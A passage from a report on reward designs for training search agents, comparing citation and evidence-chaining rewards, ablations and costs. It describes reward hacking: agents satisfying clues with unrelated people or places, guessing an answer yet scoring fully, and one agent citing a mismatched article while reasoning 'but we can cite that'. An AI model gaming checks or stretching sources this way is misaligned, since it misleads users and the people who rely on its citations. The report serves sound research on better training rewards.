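Their method also rewards up to three searches, whether or not they are useful. A later design, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), assigns 10% of the total reward to searching, 20% to citations, 20% to format and 50% to the rubric. Some designs that grade the evidence therefore still reward the calls themselves.

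#### Evidence that has to connect to the answer

The clearest measurements of gaming come from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*. Their training questions are puzzles in which several clues lead to an answer through people and places that the question doesn't name. An LLM turns each puzzle into a list of simple statements with the names left blank. A statement counts only if it passes three checks:

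1. The agent's answer fills in all the names.
2. The text that the agent retrieved from its cited pages supports the completed statement.
3. The statement connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

A correct answer gets 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for the statements that count, and a wrong answer gets nothing. The judge uses at most 20 of the addresses the agent cites, so the agent can't gain credit by citing a huge number of pages.

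Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of this design and retrained their smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of search questions.

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Full method | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| No check that statements connect to the answer | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
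| Statements also earn credit when the answer is wrong | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Without the connection check, the agent learned to satisfy clues separately with people or places that had nothing to do with its answer. If one clue describes a ferry service that began in 1962, for example, almost any ferry service that began that year would satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.3 percentage points, but they did not measure how often the agent did it.

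Rewarding statements even when the answer was wrong did more damage, leaving the agent slightly worse than one rewarded only for correct answers. Runs with well-supported statements but a wrong answer could then score above average, particularly early in training, when few runs succeed.

Training on correct answers alone reduced the number of statements the agent satisfied. On questions that the larger agents all solved, the average fell from 4.5 to 4.0 out of 10.1, while it was 5.2 with the full method. One puzzle led through Kingston to a road in Ontario. The agent trained on correct answers alone took 21 rounds, identified the road from the last few clues, guessed that the city might be Ottawa, and still got full marks. The agent trained with the full method took 41 rounds and identified Kingston.

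Even the full method may encourage an agent to stretch a source. In another published run, the puzzle describes a spy whose cover was blown in front of a group of foreign officers. The agent found an article in which a former acquaintance recognised him. It noticed the difference and reasoned, "but we can cite that". Its final answer was right, and Zhang and colleagues describe the puzzle as fully solved. A human review of 164 of the judge's decisions about statements agreed with 95.1% of them, but a judge is most likely to be lenient about small mismatches like this one.

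### What the tests cost

A penalty for each call costs almost nothing, because a program only has to count the calls. The alternatives all require extra work from a model:

| Method | Extra work for each run | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per call | None | A log of the calls |
| Proof-of-Use | One reading of an edited result, one judgement of support, and sometimes one LLM-written passage | The model's probabilities |
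| TACO | Two short answers | A known right answer |
| Connected statements | Judgements of the names and of the cited text | A puzzle that an LLM can split into statements |
| Citation reward in *DR Tulu* | Up to two judgements for every claim | Saved source text |

Proof-of-Use and TACO both train on eight runs per question, so each question requires eight edited results and eight judgements of support in Proof-of-Use, or 16 short answers in TACO. Ma and colleagues save time by reusing the model's computations for everything before the edited result. A report with 30 claims could need 60 judgements for its citations, in addition to those for the rubric. Using a cheaper judge reduces the expense. When Shao and colleagues replaced their GPT judges with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from, the agent's average score fell only from 59.6 to 58.3.

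The extra work may be worthwhile, since a penalty also suppresses useful searches. But neither Ma's team nor Feng's compares its method with a simple penalty on the same model, so it isn't clear how much the extra work helps.

### Whether any of them reward checking a date

None of the five designs has a term for the date of a source. Suppose the ferry agent has read the winter timetable and searches once more for a newer one, but finds none. Under Proof-of-Use, the agent can mark the results unhelpful and keep its perfect citation score, so the check earns neither a reward nor a penalty. Under TACO, the check has no value because the answer stays the same, and none of Zhang and colleagues' statements would depend on it. The search bonus in *DR Tulu* would reward the check if it were among the first three searches, but only because the bonus rewards any search.

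The rubric in *DR Tulu* could reward current information indirectly. An LLM writes the criteria after searching, so one of them might require the 18:00 departure, much like an item on the *DREAM* checklist. *DR Tulu* doesn't test how well its criteria reward current information.

If the answer key were outdated, TACO would penalize a tool call that corrected the agent's answer. Suppose the key still gave 19:30 for the last boat. An agent that remembered 19:30 and then found the correct time of 18:00 would get −2, and training would discourage it from reading the current timetable.

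With an up-to-date answer key, a developer could adapt both methods to reward date checks. TACO would need training questions whose answers have changed since the model learned them, so that looking for a newer source often turns a wrong answer into a right one. Proof-of-Use would need a smaller edit. For a question about a boat on 1 October, the software could change only the end date on the summer timetable, from 14 September to 14 October. An agent that reads the date should rely on the edited timetable but not the original, while an agent that ignores the date will treat the two alike.
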